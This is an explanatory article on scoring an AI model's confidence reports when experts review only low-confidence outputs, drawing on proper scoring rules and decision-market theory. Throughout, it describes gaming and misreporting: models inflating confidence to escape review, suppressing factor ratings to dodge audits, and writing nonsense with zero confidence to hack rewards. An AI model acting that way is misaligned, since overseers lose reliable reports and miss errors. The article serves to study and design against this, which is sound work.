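# Scoring confidence reports when correctness is observed only for reviewed outputs

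## Confidence reports, expert review and honest scoring

A confidence report is a number between 0 and 1 that an AI model attaches to an output to state how likely the output is to be correct. Organisations that run such models can use these reports to allocate expert time, with experts checking the outputs that have low reports and the rest going straight into use. How well this works depends on how accurate the reports are. To improve them, a developer scores them against whether the outputs are correct, but for many kinds of work this is known only after an expert checks the output.

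Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs a day and reports a confidence r for each. Experts review the 2,000 outputs with r below 0.9, and the operator releases the other 8,000 for use without review. Each output has a label y, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not, but the operator learns y only through review. The operator therefore gets 2,000 labels a day, all for outputs with r below 0.9.

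The model's belief, q, is the probability of being correct that its own information supports. An output is either right or wrong once written, so q reflects how much the model can tell about its correctness. A report r is honest when r = q, whatever the motive. If training has pushed a model to report numbers above q, its reports are dishonest in this sense whether or not the model has anything like an intention.

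### Proper scoring rules

Meteorologists were among the first to need a way of rewarding honest probabilities, and the best-known one, the Brier score, dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared distance between the report and the label, (r − y)². As Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, set it out, a forecaster who states r suffers a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. For a model whose belief is 0.8, the choices look like this:

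| Report r | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A model that is right four times out of five and reports 1 loses nothing when it is right and a full point when it is wrong. On average, it does worse than if it had reported 0.8. Misreporting adds exactly (r − q)² to the expected loss, where r is the reported confidence and q is the true probability of being correct. Here that is 0.04, while overstating by 0.1 would add only 0.01.

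Not every sensible-looking penalty makes honest reporting the best policy. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and label, a model with a 0.8 chance of being correct would receive an average penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1, so it would do best by always claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. In their convention, higher scores are better, so the Brier score becomes −(r − y)².

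Let S(r, 1) be the payment for reporting confidence r when the output is correct, and S(r, 0) the payment when it is wrong. If a model believes its output is correct with probability q, its expected payment for reporting r is q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0). For a fixed report, this is a straight line in q, running from S(r, 0) at q = 0 to S(r, 1) at q = 1. Its slope, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), is the payment spread.

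Each report corresponds to one of these lines. Under a proper rule, the honest report picks the line that is highest at the model's own q, so the upper edge of all the lines is the expected-score curve G(q), the average score of an honest reporter. G is convex because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines. The line for report r touches G at q = r and has the same slope there, so the spread between the scores for correct and incorrect outputs, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), equals G′(r). Gneiting and Raftery give the two scores as S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

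Conversely, any convex curve generates a proper rule, and any strictly convex curve generates a strictly proper one. For the Brier payment, G(q) = −q(1 − q) and the slope is 2q − 1. At a report of 0.8, the slope is 0.6, which equals the difference between the payments of −0.04 for a correct output and −0.64 for an incorrect one.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Honesty depends on whether the confidence reported for a single output matches a belief that nobody can observe directly. With labels, an observer can check calibration, which means that outputs reported at 0.95 are correct 95% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. An ECE of 0.10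 means that stated confidence is off by about ten percentage points on average.

Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for honest reports. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant report equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero while giving correct and incorrect answers the same score. If the model in the example is right on 9,200 of its 10,000 outputs and reports 0.92 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but no outputs go to review and people use all 800 wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output carries a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the reports do not separate correct outputs from wrong ones.

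A strictly proper rule does penalise the constant report, because G is strictly convex. If the model's information supports 0.97 for 8,000 outputs and 0.72 for the other 2,000, the average is still 0.92, but honestly reporting 0.97 and 0.72 gives an average Brier penalty 0.01 lower than reporting 0.92 for every output.

### Paying for correctness and confidence together

So far the output has been fixed and only the report could vary. Training a language model can change both, which creates a loophole. The spread of the Brier reward, 2r − 1, is negative for reports below 0.5, so a wrong output then scores higher than a correct one. A model that writes nonsense and reports 0 receives no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on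 the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy ended below 0.1% on all four of their question sets. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, led to the same result.

The remedy is to add the label itself to the payment: y − (r − y)². Since y is 0 or 1, y² = y, and the expression simplifies to

2ry − r².

A model that reports confidence r in an output it believes is correct with probability q has an expected score of 2rq − r², which equals q² − (r − q)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting. The first is the expected-score curve, G(q) = q², which increases as q goes from 0 to 1, so the model gains from choosing the output most likely to be correct. A correct output scores 2r more than a wrong one, and this difference is never negative. At a report of 0.9, a correct output scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

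Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced this reward to the training of reasoning models. They proved that, for any answer, the best report is the true probability of success, and that among honestly reported answers, the best is the one most likely to be right. They also noted that the same construction fails with the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

Tan and colleagues showed that a proper rule is safe against deliberate wrong answers when its curve G never slopes downwards. This means that the spread, which is the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one, is never negative. The spread of a proper rule never falls as r rises, so a designer need only check it at the lowest possible report. The reward y − w(r − y)² is safe for weights w up to 1 and exploitable above that. With w = 2, an honest model with belief q scores q(2q − 1)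 on average, which is negative for any q between 0 and one half. At q = 0.4 the honest attempt averages −0.08, so the model does better by writing gibberish and reporting 0, which scores 0.

Their experiments mostly support the theory, though unevenly. On a set of questions with some of the source material removed, double weight cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, compared with a reward for correctness alone. On a second set, of difficult mathematics questions, accuracy fell to nearly zero, but on a third, also mathematics, it barely changed. A hackable reward can therefore go unnoticed for a whole training run. They worry most about a model that gives up only on hard questions, because its overall accuracy may still look respectable.

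*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the formula 2ry − r² in a way that closely fits the review setting, starting from users who differ in how much risk they accept. A user with threshold t takes the output if the report r is at least t and otherwise declines it. The model scores 1 if the user takes a correct output, −1 if the user takes a wrong one, and 2t − 1 if the user declines. Averaging this score over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives exactly 2ry − r². The operator in the running example behaves like a user with t = 0.9, except that a declined output goes to an expert. Scoring at that threshold alone would give the model no incentive to distinguish 0.91 from 0.99, but averaging over all thresholds provides one.

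### What training on this reward achieves

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned more. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it never penalises a guess. Damani and colleagues compared this standard reward with the combined reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, trained once on 20,000 questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, some of them missing, and once on 15,000 mathematics problems.

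Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. They had first tried stating the user's threshold in the prompt and rewarding the model for declining when unsure, but the refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retrained several models under both rewards as baselines for their own variant. The table gives the three groups' results, with the correctness-only reward on the left of each pair and the combined reward on the right.

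| Study and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, paragraph questions | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues, six unfamiliar question sets | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Wu and colleagues, very hard mathematics | 36.1 → 39.5 | 0.56 → 0.18 (smoothed ECE) |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
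| Lee and Lee, mathematics, Llama 8B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 |

Calibration improves in every row. The reward seems to account for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues instructed the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, without the reward, its ECE on the paragraph questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Accuracy usually holds up, as the theory predicts, though the Llama model lost seven points. The theory describes the best possible policy, and training may not reach it.

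Calibration errors stay large on material unlike the training data. An ECE of 0.21 would be hard to accept in a scheme that releases every output with confidence above 0.9. Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and saw the same problem on factual questions, where smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 in the untrained model to 0.46, which is still very poor.

Small models can nonetheless become good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improves, on a log scale, when users can decline answers that fall below their own confidence thresholds. Their small model gained 0.80 on the hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, gained 0.21. But GPT-5 answered far more of the problems correctly (68% compared with 39.5%) and had slightly better overall calibration.

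Wang and colleagues found that, before any calibration training, three open models nearly always reported one of a few high confidence values, with fewer than 5% of reports below 0.5, even when the answers were wrong. This bunching persists because reinforcement learning learns only from the reports a model produces, and the push towards any value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model produces it. Under the combined reward, their 8-billion-parameter model's ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise, which suggests that the model was shifting its few usual values to match its average accuracy. When they moved it from an easier mathematics set to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but mean confidence by only 9.7%. An operator who releases every output above a fixed confidence threshold would get little warning that the problems had become harder.

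They fix this by first doing supervised training on examples whose confidence values cover the whole range. This training, followed by training with the combined reward, cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general reasoning.

Other groups have extended the approach beyond single answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have a model list several candidate answers, such as possible diagnoses, and apply a Brier penalty to the confidence it gives each one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies Brier-type rewards to agents' stated confidence that a whole task will succeed.

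### Where the labels come from

All of this work relies on a label for every output. Damani and colleagues check each answer against a stored one, either by exact match or with a program that checks mathematics. Wu and colleagues use hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a program can verify, and Puri and colleagues score diagnoses against a reference list. When every output has a label, the developer can give a reward of 2ry − r² on each one, whatever the model reported, and the guarantees above apply in full.

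The operator with 10,000 outputs a day has experts but no such program. The experts label the 2,000 doubtful outputs and none of the 8,000 confident ones, and the model's own confidence report determines which group an output falls into. A rule of the form S(r, y) cannot score the report on a released output because the label y is missing. The operator therefore has to decide what score to give those reports, and whether any such score can keep them honest without random review of some confident outputs.

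## What goes wrong when only reviewed outputs are scored

The operator's simplest scheme is to apply a proper scoring rule to the outputs that experts review and give the rest a score of zero, so that nobody has to guess the missing labels. But the confidence report then determines both the score an output gets if it is reviewed and how likely it is to be reviewed. A proper rule makes honest reporting the best policy for the score on review, but it doesn't account for the report's effect on the chance of review.

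### Escaping a fine, seeking a prize

The review probability π(r) is the chance that an expert reviews an output reported with confidence r. In the running example, π(r) is 1 for reports below 0.9 and 0 for the rest. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a more gradual rule, π(r) = 1 − 0.9r, under which experts review every output reported at 0, 37% of those reported at 0.7 and 10% of those reported at 1.

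Suppose the Brier penalty, −(r − y)², applies only on review, and an output has belief 0.7. An honest report has an average penalty of 0.21 on review and is reviewed 37% of the time, so the expected payment is −0.078. A report of 1 has a higher average penalty on review, 0.30, but is reviewed only 10% of the time, so the expected payment is −0.03. Because payments are never positive, overstating confidence can reduce the expected loss by making review less likely.

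Under the same rule, reporting 1 gives a lower average penalty than reporting honestly for every belief between 1/9 and 1, not just 0.7. For an output with only a 20% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.13 for an honest report and 0.08 for a report of 1.

Adding 1 to the score makes it 1 − (r − y)². If experts reviewed everything, the constant would not change which report is best. Here it rewards being reviewed, because a reviewed output now always earns something and a released one earns nothing. The honest report of 0.7 earns about 0.29 on average. A report near 0.3 scores worse on review but gets reviewed about twice as often, so it earns about 0.46, and the best policy is to understate confidence.

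The reward 2ry − r² removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers, but it also makes being reviewed worthwhile on average, because an honest reporter's expected reward is q², which is never negative. The table gives the results for a belief of q = 0.7.

| Payment on review (nothing on release) | Expected payment for reporting 0.7 | Best report | Expected payment for best report |
|---|---|---|---|
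| −(r − y)² | −0.078 | 1 | −0.030 |
| 2ry − r² | 0.181 | 0.41 | 0.256 |
| 1 − (r − y)² | 0.292 | 0.31 | 0.460 |

With the operator's sharp cut-off at 0.9, both distortions become extreme. Under the penalty, a report of 0.9 or more is never penalized, however bad the output is, so a model scores best by reporting at least 0.9 every time. All 10,000 outputs then go out unchecked, and the operator gets no labels. Under the bonus, a report of 0.9 or more gets no bonus, so the model scores best by reporting just under 0.9 whenever its belief is 0.9 or higher, and its actual belief otherwise. All 10,000 outputs then go to experts who have time to review only 2,000.

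The distortion arises because a proper score is flat around the honest report q. Under the Brier score, misreporting by a small amount d lowers the expected score by only d², while the chance of review changes in proportion to d. For small d, the expected reward therefore changes by about π′(q)·G(q)·d, where π′ is the slope of the review probability and G(q) is the average score of an honest reporter. The model gains by making review less likely when G(q) is negative and more likely when G(q) is positive. Honest reporting can be optimal only where π′(q) or G(q) is zero.

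No constant can make G(q) zero for every belief, because G is strictly convex for a strictly proper rule and so equals zero for at most two beliefs. The distortion remains for all the others. A constant in the middle can be worse than either extreme. With a payment of 0.1 − (r − y)², the best report is 1 for a belief of 0.7 but about 0.86 for a belief of 0.97. The doubtful output therefore gets the higher report, and experts check it 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the nearly certain one.

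Many training methods reinforce an answer according to how far its reward is above or below the batch average. With these methods, a developer who drops released outputs from the batch is in effect giving each of them the average reward, perhaps unintentionally.

Another flawed repair is to credit released outputs at their reported confidence. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a home exam where students state their own expected scores and the teacher can retest only some of them. Suppose retested students get the grade 2ry − r², where r is the stated score and y is the retest result, and the others get the grade they stated. Honest reporting is then optimal only if the teacher retests everyone. The paper's mechanisms instead set the grades for retested and other students jointly, so that each student faces a proper score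 on average.

Reports can influence the chance of a check, provided the payments take this into account. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) show this in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, where students grade each other's work and a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. In their model, which has only two possible grades, the assistant has less work when the chance of a check depends on the reported grade than when it is fixed. They had to design the probabilities so that honest grading remained every student's best choice.

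### An experiment on reports that attract checks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem with a different kind of report in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer. Factors might be the paragraphs of a text or the numbers in a mathematics problem. In one example, the question is which of two candidates is more likely to be hired, and the factors include the candidates' identity, their qualifications and the job requirements.

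A verifier checks a factor by replacing it and asking the question again. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that a replacement changes the answer, and the verifier estimates it from a few replacements, three by default. The score is minus the squared difference between the importance the model reported and the share of replacements that changed the answer. Each replacement requires another call to the model, so the verifier can check only some factors. A natural policy is to check factors in proportion to their reported importance.

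This policy undermines honesty. If the model rates a factor p and the verifier makes n replacements, the expected penalty for a check is (p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n. An honest report, p = Δ, removes the first term but not the second, which is the noise in the verifier's estimate. Honest ratings therefore still have an expected penalty for any factor that changes the answer only some of the time. Rating such a factor 0 avoids both the check and the penalty, so a model that rates every factor 0 scores 0, which is higher than an honest model's expected score.

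If the verifier instead fixes the check probabilities in advance, the noise lowers the expected score by the same amount whatever the model reports, and the honest report is uniquely best as long as every factor has some chance of a check. Zhang and colleagues also considered a bonus B for each checked factor that the model had rated above 0, to discourage silence. But giving a rating of p to a factor with no influence then earns B − p² per check, which is positive for any rating between 0 and √B, so the model gains by inflating its ratings of factors that do not matter.

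An experiment to measure the size of these effects used five commercial models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, school mathematics, questions that draw on several paragraphs, and yes-or-no questions that need common sense. For each of the 4,000 model-problem pairs, a simulated rational agent searched for the ratings with the highest expected payment.

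| How the verifier chooses factors | Rated honestly | Suppressed to 0 | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, plus a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independently of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The figure 63.1% appears twice, which suggests that it is the share of factors with no influence. If so, the agent's honest ratings in the first row were all zeros that happened to be true, and the agent hid every factor that had an influence.

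A mixed rule for choosing checks did nearly as well as choosing them independently of the agent's reports. When the verifier spread a tenth of its budget evenly over all factors and allocated the rest by reported importance, the agent rated about 98% of factors honestly. On a sample of 600 cases, this held for the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores, so the choice among proper scoring rules mattered far less than how the verifier chose its checks.

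For the mixed rule, Zhang and colleagues prove only that honest ratings beat rating everything 0 once the evenly spread share exceeds a threshold. They rely on the simulation to rule out partial distortions. The threshold can also be large. With five factors, two of which change the answer half the time and three of which never do, and three replacements per check, their formula gives a threshold of about 45% of the budget.

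Two differences between importance ratings and confidence reports affect how far these results carry over. A high importance rating makes a check more likely, while a high confidence report makes one less likely, so hiding a factor corresponds to overstating confidence. Factors also share a budget, so raising one rating makes checks on the others less likely, whereas π(r) depends only on the output's own report.

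The noise is also worse for confidence reports than for estimates of a factor's influence. An honest confidence report has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is the noise term above with n = 1. A verifier can reduce the noise in an influence estimate by making more replacements, but each output has only one label, so checking it again doesn't reduce the penalty. Three replacements keep the noise below 0.084, while an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21.

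Guaranteeing every output a small chance of review therefore improves confidence reports less than the 98% figure suggests. The rule π(r) = 1 − 0.9r gives every output at least a 10% chance of review, yet reporting 1 still scores much better than reporting honestly.

Making review independent of the report would restore honest reporting, but the reports could then no longer direct review to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose that, as before, the model's information supports a confidence of 0.97 for 8,000 outputs and 0.72 for the other 2,000. Reviewing the 2,000 doubtful outputs catches about 560 of the 800 errors, while reviewing 2,000 at random catches about 160.

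### Do models exploit such rules?

The simulated agent was rational, and present language models may never work out these strategies. To test this, Zhang and colleagues described the checking policy to the five models and offered them a menu of possible ratings, including the honest one and one that rated every factor 0. When the menu showed the expected payment for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose to suppress under proportional checks and to be honest under independent ones. They adapted much less when they had to infer the payments from the description.

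When payments were visible, the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest payment shown, so the result shows only that they can follow an incentive that someone else has calculated. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, the models shifted towards suppression under proportional checks, most clearly the two strongest models. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

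Models do seem to exploit simpler incentives unaided. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting where reporting high confidence helps a model get selected, rather than helping it avoid a fine. Models that were told the payment rule but given no calculator raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average. Adding a Brier score cut the increase to 0.070. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models a user deciding whether to delegate work to an AI agent, the agent severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation, and the inflation persisted on real tasks.

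A model can also benefit from the rule without exploiting it. In one case that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model was asked which of two engineering candidates is good at mathematics, a woman who failed the mathematics questions in her interview or a man who did well. The model correctly picked the man, but its answer changed when the verifier altered the candidates' identity. Because the model had rated identity 0, proportional checks would never have examined that factor, whether the model was hiding its influence or did not know about it. In the same way, a confident error goes unreviewed whether the overconfidence is strategic or an honest mistake.

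### How training finds the exploit

Reinforcement learning can reach the same strategies without any reasoning about the rules. Wang and colleagues derive that, when a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, the update for each value is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the average reward. A value with an above-average expected reward becomes more common, whatever the reason for that reward.

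Suppose a model reports 0.7, 0.9 and 1 equally often for outputs with belief 0.7, under the Brier penalty and π(r) = 1 − 0.9r. The expected scores are −0.078, −0.048 and −0.030, and their average is −0.052. Training makes 0.7 rarer and 1 more common. At first it also makes 0.9 slightly more common, but as reports of 1 increase, the average rises above −0.048 and 0.9 becomes rarer too. This happens even if the model has no information about the review rule.

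The models that Wang and colleagues examined started with mostly high confidence reports, so they need only a small change to escape a fine. Learning to report 0.3 to win a prize would probably take them longer.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with bandits, simple learners that choose a response, receive a reward and adjust. The rewards came from a checker that accepted some wrong responses. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness fell throughout the recorded training. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it improved.

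Language models learn to exploit loopholes in confidence rewards in the same way. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on a hackable reward, it sometimes ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But they saw no sign that the model exploited one of their logarithmic rewards, which was exploitable only at confidences below 1/203. Every answer in their experiments had a label, so these results do not show how fast such exploitation would spread when confidence reports determine which answers get labels.

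The escape would also be hard to notice. As reports in the example move from 0.7 to 1, the average reward rises from −0.078 to −0.030, which a developer would normally take as a sign of better calibration. But under full review, the average Brier penalty would have risen from 0.21 to 0.30.

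## Why confident outputs must keep some chance of review

Each payment in the previous section failed. No payment, even one that rewards released outputs, can keep reports honest while experts check only the doubtful outputs, unless it also rewards the model for being wrong. The argument comes from research on decision markets, where experts are paid for forecasts that also determine which forecasts get tested.

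### Forecasts that decide what gets tested

A decision market is a set of bets used to forecast the likely results of each action available to a decision maker. In *Policy Markets* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson illustrated the idea with the chance of war during the next presidential term. Traders buy and sell one asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins and a war follows, and another that pays $1 if Clinton wins. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 60, the implied chance of war under Clinton is 10%. A matching pair of assets gives the chance of war if Clinton loses. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked, because only one of the two presidencies happens.

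Hanson later proposed running a separate prediction market for each action and voiding the markets for actions not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) use an example in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* to show what goes wrong. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of making a profit. Experts take turns changing the forecasts. Each earns the quadratic score (a relative of the Brier score) of their forecast for the chosen investment, minus the score of the previous forecast. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

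| Final forecast | Solar | Wind | Company invests in | Expert's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/3 | 2/5 | Wind | 0 |
| Dishonest | 1/3 | 0 | Solar | 2/9 |

The expert knows something valuable about solar, but an honest report leads the company to choose wind, where the expert has nothing to add. If the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a project with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of one with a 2/5 chance.

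A lone expert faces the same temptation, so competition between traders is not the cause. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example, retold in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The decision maker takes whichever action the expert rates higher, and the expert earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. An honest expert earns −0.69 on average. An expert who understates the better action's chance as 0.2 gets the worse action chosen and earns −0.56 on average, because an action that fails three times out of four is easier to predict than one that fails half the time.

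Othman and Sandholm proved that no deterministic decision rule, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same report, has a strictly proper payment. The operator's cutoff at 0.9 is such a rule. Their result does not cover partly random rules, such as reviewing a tenth of the outputs reported between 0.9 and 0.95 and none above 0.95.

### The full-support theorem

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues settled the general case for markets. In their model, a decision rule turns the final forecasts into a probability for each action, and the payment can depend on the forecast, the action taken, the outcome and the probabilities of the actions. They proved that some payment makes honest forecasting always uniquely best if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability whatever the forecasts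 are.

Full support is necessary. Suppose that after some final forecast the rule never takes action k, and that two experts agree about every action except k. Only actions that can happen produce payments, so any given forecast earns both experts the same amount on average, and the best forecast for one is also best for the other. But the experts disagree about k, so their honest forecasts differ. At least one of them therefore does no worse by misreporting.

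Chen and colleagues prove the other direction by constructing a payment that works for any rule with full support. The payment divides each score by the probability of the action that produced it. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each midterm. If students know that some questions will never be graded, they stop studying for them.

A model reporting confidence in its own output is closer to a single expert whose report sets the probabilities of each action than to a trader in a market, where the final forecast may be somebody else's. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, had already found all the proper payments for the single-expert case. As with ordinary scoring rules, the expected-score curve G must be convex. Wherever a report rules out an action, G must also be flat with respect to the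 forecasts for that action. No strictly proper payment exists if two different beliefs lead to the same probabilities and differ only about an action with zero probability.

Some rules without full support avoid that condition, and Chen and Kash left these as an open problem. The 2014 article showed that, under a strictly proper payment, a single expert's report can rule out an action only if other reports arbitrarily close to it rule out none. Reports that rule out an action can therefore never fill a whole range, such as 0.9 to 1.

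### Which action needs a positive probability

The theorem's common summary, that every action must stay possible, needs a correction before it applies to review. In the energy example, each action has its own chance of success, and taking an action reveals whether it succeeded. An output is right or wrong whether it is reviewed or released, but only review reveals which.

Chen and Kash allow each action to have its own set of possible outcomes, so the review problem fits their model. Review has two outcomes, correct and wrong, with probabilities q and 1 − q. Release has one certain outcome, "no label". The proof needs two beliefs that differ only about the excluded action. Beliefs cannot differ about release, because everyone knows what it will reveal, so an operator may review every output, or every output in some range of reports, without harming honesty. Beliefs with different values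 of q do differ about review, so the proof applies when review is excluded. For example, a model with belief 0.91 and one with belief 0.99 receive the same score from any report that experts never check.

The theorem requires only that review stay possible, and an operator can meet this condition much more easily than most decision makers can. In Chen and colleagues' example, a project manager choosing between two developers must be willing to sometimes hire the slower one to keep the forecasts honest. They doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised this, and they see a more credible design as a precondition for using decision markets in practice. An operator only has to promise that experts will sometimes check an output that is probably fine. This takes some expert time and may catch an error, and it never requires releasing a doubtful output.

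The operator does not have to announce the review probabilities either. Chen and colleagues point out that experts need only believe that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the payment will account for that chance. An operator could spot-check more outputs on a quiet day and fewer on a busy one, as long as the payment uses that day's probability.

### Why an unreviewed range makes the reward curve flat

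The theorem rules out strictly honest reporting above a cutoff. It also implies a stronger result about the reward for correctness, which the decision-market papers do not state for the review setting.

Let A(r) be whatever the model earns when an output reported at r is released, and let S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) be its payments if experts review the output and find it correct or wrong. A(r) can depend on the report but not on the label, because nobody sees the label. A model with belief q that reports r then expects

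(1 − π(r))·A(r) + π(r)·[q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0)].

For a fixed report, everything here except q is a constant, so the expected payment is a straight line in q. Its slope is

π(r)·[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)],

which is the review probability times the payment spread. The payment on release moves the line up or down but cannot tilt it.

As with ordinary scoring rules, honest reporting is best if the line for each report r touches the expected-score curve G at q = r. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, proved that this holds in general whenever the payment is linear in what the person reporting knows, and they list payments for decision making among the special cases. So G must be convex, and wherever it is smooth,

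π(r)·[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)] = G′(r).

With the combined reward, 2ry − r², and review of every output, the slope of G and the spread are both 1.9 at a report of 0.95. If experts review only one in ten of the outputs reported at 0.95, the spread must be 19 to produce the same curve.

If π(r) is zero, the left side is zero however large the spread, so the line for that report is horizontal. G lies on or above every line, so a horizontal line can touch G only at G's lowest point. An honest model whose report guarantees release therefore earns the lowest average reward that any honest model can get.

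Under the operator's cutoff, every report of 0.9 or higher guarantees release, so G stays at its lowest value from 0.9 to 1. Because G is convex, it cannot rise anywhere before 0.9. The total expected reward, counting payments on both review and release, therefore never increases as the output becomes more likely to be correct.

The result can also be derived without calculus. If two reports above the cutoff received different scores on release, a model would always choose the higher-scoring one, so all reports above the cutoff must receive the same score, c. A model with belief 0.5 could report 0.95 and receive c for certain. To keep it honest, the average score for reporting 0.5 must be at least c. Doubtful outputs must therefore score at least as well on average as confident ones.

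A simple scheme satisfies this condition. The model scores 0 when an output is released without review. When an output is reviewed, the model scores 0.9 if it is wrong and −0.1 if it is correct. If the model believes an output is correct with probability q, its average score for that output on review is 0.9 − q, so it does best by sending exactly the outputs with q below 0.9 to the experts. But an output with q = 0.97 scores 0, while one that is certainly wrong scores 0.9. If the model can choose what to write, it does best by writing nonsense and flagging it, and all 10,000 outputs go to review.

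This is the hackable reward that Tan and colleagues warned about, but here the designer cannot fix it by adding the label to the reward, because released outputs have no label. The only other possibility is to make G constant from 0 to 1. Honest outputs then all receive the same reward on average, so the reward gives the model no reason to be correct or to report its confidence carefully.

If nobody checks a model's confident reports, the score cannot keep them honest, though they may still be honest for other reasons. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer, might also report its confidence honestly on work that nobody checks. The results so far give limited support for relying on this, because Wu and colleagues' mathematics-trained model stayed poorly calibrated on factual questions.

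### The one report that needs no review

If G is strictly convex, it has a single lowest point, so at most one report can go without review. The scoring rule determines which report that is.

| Score under full review | Expected-score curve G(q) | Slope G′(q) | Report that needs no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ry − r² | q² | 2q | 0 |
| −(r − y)² | −q(1 − q) | 2q − 1 | 0.5 |

The combined reward at r = 0 is 0 whether the output is correct or wrong, and the Brier penalty at r = 0.5 is 0.25 either way. Experts can skip reviewing outputs with these reports because the label would not change the score.

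A designer can move the exempt report by choosing a different curve, but moving it to the top of the scale makes G decrease over the whole range from 0 to 1, which again rewards the model for being wrong. For outputs that are more likely to be correct to score higher, the exempt report has to be 0.

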